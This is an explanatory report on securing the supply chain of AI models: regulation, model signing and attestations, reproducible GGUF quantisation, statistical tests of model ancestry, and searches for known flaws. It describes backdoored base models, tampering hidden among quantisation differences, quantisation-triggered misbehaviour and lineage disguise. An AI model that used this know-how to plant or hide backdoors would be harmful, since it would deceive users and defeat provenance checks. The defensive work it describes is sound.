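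The Act does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a commercial activity. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not have to meet a five-year support period. The publisher of a free model may therefore have no duty to provide fixes to its users, even if the Act does cover weights.

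A business that puts the free model into its own product cannot rely on that exemption. It has to exercise due diligence when it chooses outside components and report any flaw it finds in one to whoever maintains it. With an unmaintained model, there may be nobody to receive the report, and the business, as the manufacturer, still has to deal with the flaw. The company in the running example isn't a manufacturer under the Act because it only sorts its own messages, but it would become one if it sold the message sorter.

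The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation current and give information to businesses that build on the models, but it doesn't require repairs. A provider is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under an open licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, whose providers must also assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The classifier is not a general-purpose model, since it does one narrow task. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do not apply yet.

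Abraham and Bucknall argue that the European rules leave silent updates largely unresolved because the rules use terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without tying them to a model's behaviour. The European Commission's guidance includes a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning, and a provider could alter a safety filter with very little computation. They propose a new evaluation after a large change in measured abilities, updated documentation after a smaller shift in behaviour, and a public notice after a change to a component such as a filter. The proposal is not current law, and its numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

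ETSI, a European standards body, tells developers in its standard to provide security updates where possible, to notify those who run the system, and to have a plan for risks they can't remove with an update. It also recommends testing a major update as if it were a new model. Because updates are only expected "where possible", a developer may decide that retraining is too expensive and not provide one.

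NIST, the US standards institute, has a profile that extends its general advice on secure software development to AI models. The profile is for those who build models, build systems with them or buy those systems. It recommends continuing to find and respond to vulnerabilities but sets no minimum support period.

A company can bind a supplier to either voluntary text by writing it into a contract. For a purchased model, the contract should also state when support ends and whether it covers the weights, and require notice before the supplier changes a pinned version. No such contract covers the free classifier, so any duty to repair it would have to come from elsewhere.

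## Checking a model's origin with hashes, signatures and signed build records

Even if nobody is obliged to repair the classifier, the company can use several kinds of evidence to help check whether its files are the ones the publisher released.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody recorded | Who made the file |
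| Signature | A particular person or organisation vouched for the file, and nobody has changed it since | How they made it and whether it is safe |
| Attestation | What the signer claims about how someone made or tested the file | Whether the claim is true |
| Transparency log | Somebody signed under a given identity, in a public record that nobody can quietly edit | Whether anyone reads the record |

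The company has only hashes for the classifier. The repository has shown no activity since December 2023, before the main signature format for models appeared in 2025. The hashes would match the hub's even if somebody had replaced the files there before the company downloaded them.

### Who vouches for a file

Signing requires a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can get. Signing software hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash. The check fails if the file has changed since.

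*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends treating a signed statement as a claim by a named party. The party may claim that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process and inputs, or has a property such as a particular test score. Users decide whether they trust the party before they check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they can stop trusting the party that made it.

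A valid signature from a stranger therefore provides very little assurance. The company has to know in advance whose signature to expect, and it shouldn't rely on the model's own page for the name, because someone who took over that page could replace the model, the signature and the name together.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format that covers all of a model's files with a single signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced it in June 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher's software works through these steps:

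1. It lists the model's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It hashes each file. It can hash several files at once and split very large ones into portions.
3. It writes the names and hashes into a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It can also compute one root hash that stands for the whole model.
4. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate signature file.

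After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. The check fails if any hash doesn't match.

Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a single manifest of all the files, because an attacker could combine the weights from one version of a model with the tokenizer from another and every signature would still be valid. A signed manifest also covers the configuration file, which carried the attack in CVE-2026-4372.

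Files added later also matter, since a stray Python file was enough to exploit one of the Diffusers flaws. IBM, which signs its Granite language models, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any files before they run the check. Its command skips files that the version-control program Git creates. The check doesn't cover skipped files, so the list of them should be as short as possible.

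CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. OpenSSF also recommends a check when someone uses the model as the starting point for another.

A valid signature doesn't make a pickle file safe to load, because the signer may have put malicious code in the file. CoSAI says a company can enforce other rules alongside the signature check, such as a ban on pickle files.

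### Signing with a key or with an identity

OMS supports several ways to sign. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists them:

- **Raw key:** the publisher signs with a private key that has no information about its owner attached. Users have to find out for themselves whose key it is.
- **Self-signed certificate:** the publisher attaches a name to the key, but nobody else confirms the name. Many companies' security rules discourage this.
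- **Certificate from an authority:** a public or company-run authority confirms who owns the key.
- **Sigstore:** the publisher logs in with an existing account and doesn't have to look after a key.

Long-lived keys can leak, and whoever has a leaked key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Publishers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a hardware device, which the reference tool *model-signing 1.1.1* supports.

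Sigstore, a free service for signing software, removes the need for a long-term key that could be stolen. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to the publisher's account. The publisher signs the manifest with this key, and Sigstore records the event in a public transparency log. This is called keyless signing, although it does use a temporary key.

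Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows the commands in version 1.0 of the tool. To check a signature, the user enters the signer's expected identity and the identity provider. For Granite, the identity is an IBM email address.

An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a malicious model, but the signing leaves an entry in the log. The log is append-only, so people can add entries but not remove or change them. A publisher that watches the log will see a signature it didn't make. This protection is weakest for old models, because a publisher that has stopped answering reports probably isn't watching the log either.

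### Records of how a model was made

A signed manifest doesn't show which data or parent model the publisher used. Publishers can provide this information in an attestation. In-toto, a framework for signed records of software production, defines a common structure for attestations. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim. OMS uses the same structure for its manifest.

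SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for secure software production. It defines a predicate for describing how somebody built a file. Suppose the company fine-tunes the classifier on its own messages. Its record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | New weights file, with its SHA-256 hash |
| Parent model | The 2021 classifier, with the hash of its weights |
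| Training data | 20,000 labelled customer messages, with a hash of the dataset |
| Training code | Commit hash of the training script |
| Environment | Hash of the lock file and of the container image |
| Signer | The company's training server |

To trace the new model, an auditor hashes its weights file, finds the record for that hash and checks who signed it. The auditor then looks for the parent model's record in the same way. The trail ends at the classifier because its makers left no such record, so the company has to infer the rest of the ancestry from the weights.

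The company can also find models derived from the classifier by searching for every record that lists its hash as a parent. Unlike a bill of materials based on model cards, a signed record shows who made the claim and exactly which file it concerns.

The claim may still be wrong. In ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes repeat the build and compare the results. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that randomness in training and differences between machines make this difficult for models. Repeating the classifier's training would probably give slightly different weights, so a mismatch would not prove the claim false.

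Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks such records before a model enters a company's systems. The gate would admit, block or quarantine the model and record the reasons. In their example, a checkpoint with no signer and an unsafe file format goes into quarantine until someone converts it or supplies the missing evidence. The gate would also quarantine the company's pickle copy of the classifier. The researchers have not yet tested the gate and acknowledge that it can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

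For now, publishers mostly offer signatures without build records. In September 2025, CoSAI described support for signed provenance as an aim for future releases of the OMS tool.

### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the hubs in signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but an NVIDIA white paper describes complete coverage as an "eventual goal". Users can look for a "Signed" badge on a model's page.

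Users still have to check these signatures themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums. But to check the signature, the user has to find which catalogue version the software uses, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate command. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so keeping an earlier copy gives the user some protection if an attacker takes over the service.

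NVIDIA's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, so the user has to trust that NVIDIA got the right files from Meta. Similarly, if Hugging Face today signed every old model it hosts, the signatures wouldn't show whether the files were authentic before they were signed.

Individual publishers can upload signature files with their models on Hugging Face. IBM announced that it signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints there. According to Red Hat's documentation, the company has distributed a Granite model as a signed container image, which users check with a public key and a different tool. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OMS format, reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, is adopting it.

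Hugging Face does not appear to verify OMS signatures. OpenSSF recommends that hubs sign each model under the uploader's account, verify the signature and display the result, while letting users verify it independently. Until Hugging Face does this, a signature file in a repository is useful only to people who verify it themselves.

Once the company has matched its copy of the classifier to the hub's history, it can create an OMS manifest and sign it with a company key. From then on, it can detect changes to the files on its servers, but the signature provides no evidence of what happened to them before signing.

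### What signing and checking cost

The signature covers only the short manifest, so nearly all the signing time goes into hashing the model's files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the method, compared with 34 seconds to save it as a PyTorch file.

At four bytes per weight, GPT2-XL takes up about 6.4 gigabytes, so the slowest method processes roughly 250 megabytes a second. At that rate, the classifier would take about one second and a 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would take about nine minutes, though hashing files in parallel would shorten this. Spoczynski and Melara also say that a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor.

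A few minutes of checking matters little for a server that loads its model once a week, but it matters more for a service that starts new servers whenever traffic rises, or for a company that checks dozens of large models a day.

Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the graphics processor, where the model usually runs. They report that this made checking models up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor, though a company with only small models has little to gain. The check takes place as the model enters the graphics processor's memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to swap the file between checking and loading.

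### The gap between the signed file and the quantised copy

People who run language models on their own computers often use a quantised copy made by someone other than the original publisher. The publisher's signature doesn't cover this copy, since quantisation changes nearly all of the file. The person who made the copy could sign it, but users would learn only who made it, not whether it was a faithful conversion of the original.

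Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could check the conversion by repeating it. They studied GGUF, the file format of a popular program called llama.cpp, and defined a rate:

independent verifiability rate = files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit / files examined

In August 2026, researchers took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they chose one typical file and read its header, which describes the contents. They then checked whether an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the conversion software's version and the environment it ran in. They also searched all 198 model cards for this information.

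None of the 198 repositories met all the requirements. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them (74.7%), or 111 (56.1%) on a stricter definition that requires the full-precision weights to be in the same repository. Only 19 model cards listed the llama.cpp release the publisher had used, and none listed the compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting.

The rate of zero makes the problem look worse than it is. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. The study measures what publishers disclose, and an outsider can sometimes still rebuild the file by guessing the missing details.

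#### Why the same conversion gives different files

Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. They reproduced one of the eight using only the information on the model cards. With two missing details added, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

One missing detail was the exact quantisation recipe. A label such as Q4_K_M suggests that the weights take up about four bits each, but publishers often keep some parts of the model at higher precision. For one small model, the researchers tried to reproduce all 23 quantised versions that the publisher offered. They couldn't reproduce any of them from the label alone, but they reproduced all 23 once they had the recipe. Each finished file has the recipe in its header, so a determined outsider can recover it.

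The other detail was how the compiler handled arithmetic. Quantisation divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number. In simplified form:

weight ≈ scale of the block × stored number

The quantisation software searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation and round once, while others round after each operation. The results differ very slightly, but the difference can change which scale the software chooses and therefore which numbers it stores. In one comparison, two computers produced different files from the same weights for three of the four types of quantisation tested.

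Turning off the combined operation made each of the four types identical on both computers, with almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the operation off and 10.744 with the default setting, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, a proposal to turn the operation off by default in llama.cpp was still pending.

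The calibration data, a file of statistics about which weights matter most, has to come from the publisher. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. They also could not reproduce one of the eight model files with any of the six software configurations they tried. Its publisher had made it with an older release of llama.cpp, so the method may work less well for old models.

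#### Why small differences are a risk

A check that accepts small differences between a file and the rebuilt copy can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai tested this approach on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that an attacker could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes among the differences that legitimate conversions produce. In a separate test, they made targeted changes that altered the model's next word for two of three prompts, and none of their statistical checks detected them.

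Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and the user checks k of them, then:

chance of finding an altered block ≈ 1 − e^(−k × m / N)

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, the user has to check roughly 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If only one is altered, the user has to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

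#### The proposed remedy

Liu and Tsai therefore want exact rebuilding to become normal practice. Whoever quantises a model would sign a manifest with hashes of the original weights and the calibration file, the full recipe, the software environment and the other parts of the model, such as the tokenizer and chat template. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Ordinary users could then look up the results without rebuilding the model themselves. Over 96% of Debian's packages are reproducible in its tests, which shows that exact rebuilding can work on a large scale.

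The remedy covers only the conversion. Other researchers have shown that someone can prepare original weights that misbehave only after quantisation. An honest conversion of those weights would still produce the misbehaviour. The trials also covered few models, mostly from one publisher, and no quantisation methods that run on graphics processors.

If the company needs a quantised model, it can download the signed original, check the signature, convert the model itself and sign the result, without waiting for volunteers. It should then run its security tests on the quantised copy, because that is the file its servers will load.

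### Authentic but out of date

All these checks can succeed on a model with a known backdoor. If the publisher signed the weights before anyone found the backdoor, the signature remains valid afterwards. A valid signature on an outdated model proves that the model is authentic, but not that it is safe or that anyone still supports it.

A signing certificate's expiry date doesn't show whether a model is outdated. A Sigstore certificate expires soon after signing, and the user's software only has to confirm that it was valid when the model was signed. Checks may start to fail when a conventional certificate expires, but that date depends on how the publisher manages its keys.

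Revoking the signer's certificate makes sense after a key leaks, but it would be too broad a way to withdraw one model, because it would also cast doubt on every sound model the publisher had signed with the same key. CoSAI's guidance does not set out a way to revoke the signature on a single model. A hub or publisher could instead keep a signed list of the hashes of withdrawn models, which loaders would check before loading a file. The list would miss quantised and fine-tuned copies, because their hashes differ from the original's. Somebody would also have to add each withdrawn model to the list, and an unmaintained model may have nobody to do so.

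A signed status notice could identify the model by its hash and show whether the publisher still supports it, which flaws are known and what has replaced it. In a GitHub discussion of model signing, ralphbean describes how attestations can sit alongside an OMS signature, so a publisher could add a notice years later without signing the model again. A hub or security company that users trust could also issue one.

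SLSA already has a similar type of record for the results of a check. Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* shows its fields, including who did the check, when, under which policy and with what result. A notice about a model would need the date most, because without it an attacker could show users an old notice saying that the publisher still supports the model.

The date could also show that a publisher has stopped work without announcing it. Suppose a publisher issues a notice every 30 days and the company accepts only notices less than 90 days old. If the publisher stops, the last notice becomes too old within 90 days, and the company's software raises an alarm. A list of withdrawn models can't do this, because a model that was abandoned but never withdrawn doesn't appear on it. However, the software would also raise an alarm about a good model if its publisher forgot to renew the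 notice.

The company can apply the same rule to the classifier without the publisher's help. It signs the inventory entry, including the next review date of 30 December, and has a program check whether that date has passed. The program should run every day, because a check only at loading could miss a server that has been running for months. It should also warn the model's owner before it blocks anything, or a missed review could stop the company from sorting its customers' messages.

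## Inferring a model's ancestry when records are missing

Suppose the company also runs a small language model that drafts replies to customers. Someone downloaded it two years ago, and its model card lists no parent model. An advisory then reports a backdoor in a popular open base model. If the reply model descends from that base model, it may have the same backdoor. The reply model's publisher doesn't answer messages and left no signed record of its training, so the company has to work out the ancestry from the model itself.

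### How often publishers declare a parent

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found a base_model tag on 568,496 (29.6%). Since few models on the hub are trained from scratch, most of the missing tags are probably omissions. Qin and colleagues' figure of about 65% for text classifiers also counts parents that publishers described but did not tag.

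A tag may also be wrong. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen without intent to mislead, for example when someone re-uploads another person's model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) concludes that most model metadata gives no accurate information about heritage. If an advisory is serious, a declared parent is worth testing too.

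The company should start with two quick checks, comparing the reply model's weight hash and configuration files with the base model's. If the hashes match, the weights are an exact copy. If the layers in the configuration files match, the reply model may have been fine-tuned from the base model, but this isn't proof, since many unrelated models share an architecture.

### Comparing weights

Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with the parent model's weights. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar individual weights, even if they give similar answers.

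Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Simply measuring the distance between two sets of weights can mislead, because earlier researchers had found some related pairs further apart than unrelated ones. The main tests instead use the order of the hidden units, the small components that make up a layer. This order is arbitrary, since anyone could shuffle the units along with their connections and the layer would still compute the same thing. Fine-tuning normally leaves each unit in its place. The test works as follows:

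1. It takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in one with a similar unit in the other.
2. It checks whether the pairs have matching positions, so that unit 1 goes with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
3. It expresses the agreement as a rank correlation, which is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
4. It combines the layers into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models were unrelated.

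For a layer with n units, the correlation is:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (n × (n² − 1))

In a layer with 1,000 units, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.1, so even partial agreement is strong evidence.

The researchers tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For the fine-tunes of Llama 2, the p-values were too small for ordinary software to represent. The researchers also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

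That version of the test requires both models to have the same architecture. A second version also works across architectures, and it matched layers of Llama 3.2 3B to layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta cut down to make it. So one model may descend from another even if their configuration files list different numbers of layers.

### Comparing answers

If either model is available only as a hosted service, the company can't compare weights and has to compare answers instead. The similarity of those answers alone is not a reliable sign of ancestry. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from its parent than two separately trained models did.

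*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect model was derived from a candidate parent. The test uses control models, which are built for similar tasks to the candidate but aren't ancestors of the suspect. The tester sends every model the same unfinished sentences and records the first token of each answer. The sentences need several plausible continuations, because nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. The suspect counts as derived from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with any control.

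Suppose the company sends 500 prompts to the reply model, the base model named in the advisory and several controls. The reply model gives the same next token as the base model in 68% of cases and the same as the closest control in 52%. If the two rates were independent, the calculation would be:

standard error = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 500) ≈ 0.031

z = (0.68 − 0.52) / standard error ≈ 5.2

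Chance would produce a gap this large about once in ten million tries.

Nikolić and colleagues make the test stricter as the number of controls grows. With ten controls and a 5% significance level, the smallest of the ten p-values must be no more than 0.005, the next no more than 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This is more cautious than necessary for a single candidate named in advance, because that candidate already has to beat every control.

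#### Why a paired test is better

The two rates aren't really independent, because every model answered the same prompts. On an easy prompt, the reply model will probably agree with both the base model and the control, which reveals nothing about its ancestry. A paired test counts only the prompts on which the reply model agrees with one of them and not the other. The 500 answers might divide like this:

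| | Same as control | Different from control |
|---|---|---|
| Same as base model | 230 | 110 |
| Different from base model | 30 | 130 |

The totals are the same as before, with 340 matches (68%) for the base model and 260 (52%) for the control. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, uses only the 110 and the 30:

z = (110 − 30) / √(110 + 30) ≈ 6.8

The evidence is stronger than it appeared in the first calculation because the two sets of matches overlap. With less overlap, z would be lower. The paired test accounts for this overlap, whereas the procedure Nikolić and colleagues describe uses only the two rates and the number of prompts.

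#### Why the controls decide what the result means

A high z means that the reply model is closer to the base model than to the controls. Whether that implies descent depends on which controls the company chose. Suppose the company adds a control from the base model's publisher, trained separately on much the same text, and the reply model agrees with it in 66% of cases. The gap shrinks to two percentage points, and z, calculated the first way, falls to about 0.7. The 68% agreement with the base model then no longer points to descent, because shared training text could explain it.

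Separately trained models can agree this often. In one of the study's two collections, pairs of pre-trained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium agreed on 64%. The opposite mistake is to use a control that descends from the base model. That control would agree with the reply model for the same reason the base model does, and could hide a real relationship.

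Using too few controls can also make the test unreliable. With four controls chosen at random, only 55% of the reported parents were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct in a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. For the reply model, good controls would be general language models of a similar size and age, plus several models trained for customer service.

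#### How accurate the output test is

The general-purpose collection had 100 fine-tunes of ten models with one to four billion weights. The more varied collection had 383 derived models and 57 pre-trained ones, all with fewer than a billion weights. The researchers used every pre-trained model as a control and did not tell the tester which parent to suspect. In the table below, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the tester found.

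| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts identifies more of the true parents, but it also makes the test sensitive to small similarities unrelated to descent, which lowers precision. At 500 prompts, a positive result is good evidence if the controls are suitable, but a negative result is weak evidence because the tester missed 44% of the derived models in the second collection.

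The figures for the smaller models are also less certain than they look, because some publishers had not declared a parent and the researchers inferred it from names, descriptions or similar weights. Any wrong inferences would affect the scores.

Choosing prompts on which the known models tend to disagree reduces the number of prompts the test needs. With this method, 500 prompts did about as well as 3,000 random ones. However, the chosen prompts are not a random sample, so the p-values lose their formal guarantee.

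### Working out which model came first

A link between two models doesn't show which one is the parent. This matters if the advisory concerns a backdoor that someone added while fine-tuning another model from the same base. The reply model would be a sibling of that model and would never have had the backdoor. The tests by Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish a parent from a sibling.

Horwitz and colleagues reconstruct whole family trees of models from their weights. They link models whose weights are close together and infer each link's direction from the weights' kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values they include. They then search for the tree with the lowest total penalty.

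Ogawa and colleagues reconstruct trees without access to the weights. They need only the probability that each model assigns to a given text, which some hosted services provide. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants tend to keep some of that gain. For each possible parent and child, the method measures how the probabilities change on each training task and calculates a score:

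score = largest gain − (second-largest gain or largest loss, whichever is greater)

In a hypothetical model family, someone trains a base model on medical questions to produce model A, and someone else trains A on customer messages to produce model B. The changes are in the average log-probability per token.

| Proposed parent and child | Change on medical questions | Change on customer messages | Score |
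|---|---|---|---|
| Base to A | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A to B | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base to B | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The two true links score highest because only one round of training separates each parent from its child. The method then selects the tree with the highest total score.

The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models from Llama and Qwen models with about three or eight billion weights. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time with the original training examples, but only 56% of the time with similar examples not used in training. Always naming the root as the parent would have been right 32% of the time. In the trees built from the eight-billion-weight Llama, the method identified only 23% of parents when the researchers used examples from outside the training data, which was worse than always naming the root.

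Even these results required knowing the root and the training tasks, and having every model in the family. A company investigating an abandoned model will rarely have all of that. Weights are much more informative when available. In the same trees, distances between weights recovered every link, though not its direction.

#### Checking a claimed parent

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether a particular model is the direct parent of another. They construct a third model to represent what fine-tuning changed:

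third model = parent's starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights

The researchers give the same inputs to all three models. If the claimed parent is genuine, the responses of the child and the third model should together resemble the parent's. A small network trained on known parent–child pairs combines the responses and produces a similarity score.

In one family of image classifiers, scores typically peaked at 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents, and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. Among language models from Hugging Face, the method detected 97% of related pairs in the Llama 3.1 8B family and wrongly linked 2% of unrelated pairs. For the Qwen2.5 1.5B family, the figures were 99% and 1%. The method was also good at rejecting false claims of direct parenthood; in the Llama family, a true parent–child pair would score higher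 than a false one about 98% of the time.

The method is hard to apply to the company's question because it requires the parent's starting weights. The researchers did not have these for Llama 3.1 8B, so they used the finished Llama model as the starting point and tested its fine-tunes as parents. To test the base model as a parent, the company would need the random weights the base model had before training, which publishers rarely release.

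### When the tests fail

Heavy retraining affects output tests sooner than weight tests. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2, had 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third as much as Llama 2's original training. The weight tests still linked the two models. An output test could miss the link if Llemma's answers had moved closer to those of a control model.

**Distillation** can hide a model's origin from a weight test. If the small model starts from new random weights and learns only from the larger model's answers, Zhu and colleagues consider the two independent, and their tests give the same result. The small model may still have learned unwanted behaviour from those answers. Some distilled models share weights with their teacher, and Zhu and colleagues' test linked one of these, DistilGPT2, to GPT-2. Shang and colleagues tried to trace distilled image classifiers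 by distilling them back into the original architecture. They detected 76% of the classifiers when the copy was fairly accurate and 36% when it was poor.

**Merging** gives a model more than one parent, so Ogawa and colleagues exclude it from their family tree, which allows only one. The output test by Nikolić and colleagues also names at most one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a set of related models. The test repeatedly finds a model that is unusually similar to the suspect, adds it to the set and checks the remaining models, stopping when none is unusually similar. The set is meant to include every true relative with a chosen level of confidence. Weight tests can also examine individual parts of a model. Zhu and colleagues used this approach to identify components that StripedHyena, a model with a mixed architecture,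 probably shares with Mistral 7B.

**Shared training data** can make unrelated models look related, mainly in tests that compare their outputs. To see whether it also affects tests that compare weights, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data but from different random initial weights. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and all were far larger than those for related models.

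**Deliberate disguise** is harder to rule out. Shuffling the hidden units would defeat the simpler weight test without changing the model's answers. The second version of the test resists this, and it still recognised a Llama 2 fine-tune after the researchers had retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks from scratch. However, it has no formal guarantee, and a determined person might find another disguise. Nikolić and colleagues did not address publishers who alter a model's answers to avoid detection. If an old model has an empty card, neglect is a more likely explanation than disguise.

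**Checking many candidate parents** produces false matches even with an accurate test. If a test wrongly links 2% of unrelated pairs, checking the reply model against 1,000 unrelated base models would give about 20 false parents. The company has a lower risk of a false match because the advisory names only one candidate. When Nikolić and colleagues gave their tester a specific suspected parent, its precision rose to nearly 100%, while recall stayed about the same.

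### What a match means for the flaw

If the weight test links the reply model to the base model, the company should treat the reply model as possibly affected. It still has to test for the backdoor, because fine-tuning sometimes removes backdoors. Knowing the base model can help with this test. Ogawa and colleagues cite a backdoor detection method that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model's weights and works less well without them.

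In the inventory, the company should record the inferred parent separately from any declared one, along with the test, the date, the result and both models' hashes. For an output test, it should also keep the prompts and the list of controls. If somebody later finds a better control, such as a separately trained model from the same publisher, the company can add it and check whether the match still holds.

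## Finding out whether a model has a known flaw

After tracing ancestry, the company has several models to look up: the classifier, its parent DistilBERT, DistilBERT's parent BERT, and the base model from which the reply model probably descends. For ordinary software packages, audit tools largely automate this step by comparing installed versions with public lists of flaws. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) conclude in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or are still immature. The company therefore has to search several places itself.

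### The order of the search

Advisories for the loader are the first thing to check, since they list the exact affected versions and usually a fix. A tool such as pip-audit can check all the packages in the lock file in one run. It should report CVE-2025-32434 for the classifier's server, because that flaw affects the server's old version of PyTorch.

The next step is to check the scan results on the hub. Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the results next to each file. The page for *malicious-models-repo*, a user's collection of files with names like malicious_pickle.pkl, shows an example of bad results. A notice at the top reports six unsafe files, and the entry for each flagged pickle file lists the functions it imports. One of them is posix.system, which runs a system command and which a set of weights should not need. The scan results apply to the company's copy of a file only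 if its hash matches that of the hub's copy.

The third place to look is Insights DB, a database of reports on flaws in individual models. Protect AI, a security company whose results also appear on Hugging Face, publishes it. A report can refer to a particular commit of a model, so the company using the model should compare that commit with the one in its inventory.

Then the company reads whatever the publisher has written since release, including changes to the model card, answers in the discussions and security notices on GitHub. Scanners can't find some of the problems reported there, such as the bias that a contributor described in a note added to the classifier's card in 2022.

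The company then repeats the search for each parent, leaving out the loader, which it has already checked. A parent's flaw matters only if the child could have inherited it. Malicious code in a parent's pickle file doesn't reach a child whose weights are in safetensors, but a backdoor in the parent's weights might.

The inventory should record where the company searched, when, and for which hashes. If the search finds nothing, the company should record "no entry found" rather than "safe", because an empty result doesn't show that the model has no flaws.

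### What a scanner's flag means

A pickle scanner typically reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they name against a list of dangerous ones. A flagged file may therefore steal passwords, or it may only use a function that someone could abuse.

Whether a flagged file is dangerous can also depend on the software that opens it. A scanner may flag a GGUF file because its chat template could run code when the model loads. JFrog, another security company that scans models, says the only publicly known case requires a version of the llama-cpp-python library older than 0.2.72. The same file can't run code this way in a newer version or in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. You can tell from the loader row in the inventory whether this risk applies.

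A flag on a model matters even if the model's name looks harmless. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a model called test-lora-weights. Its files, when loaded in a controlled environment, started system commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it at the time of the report.

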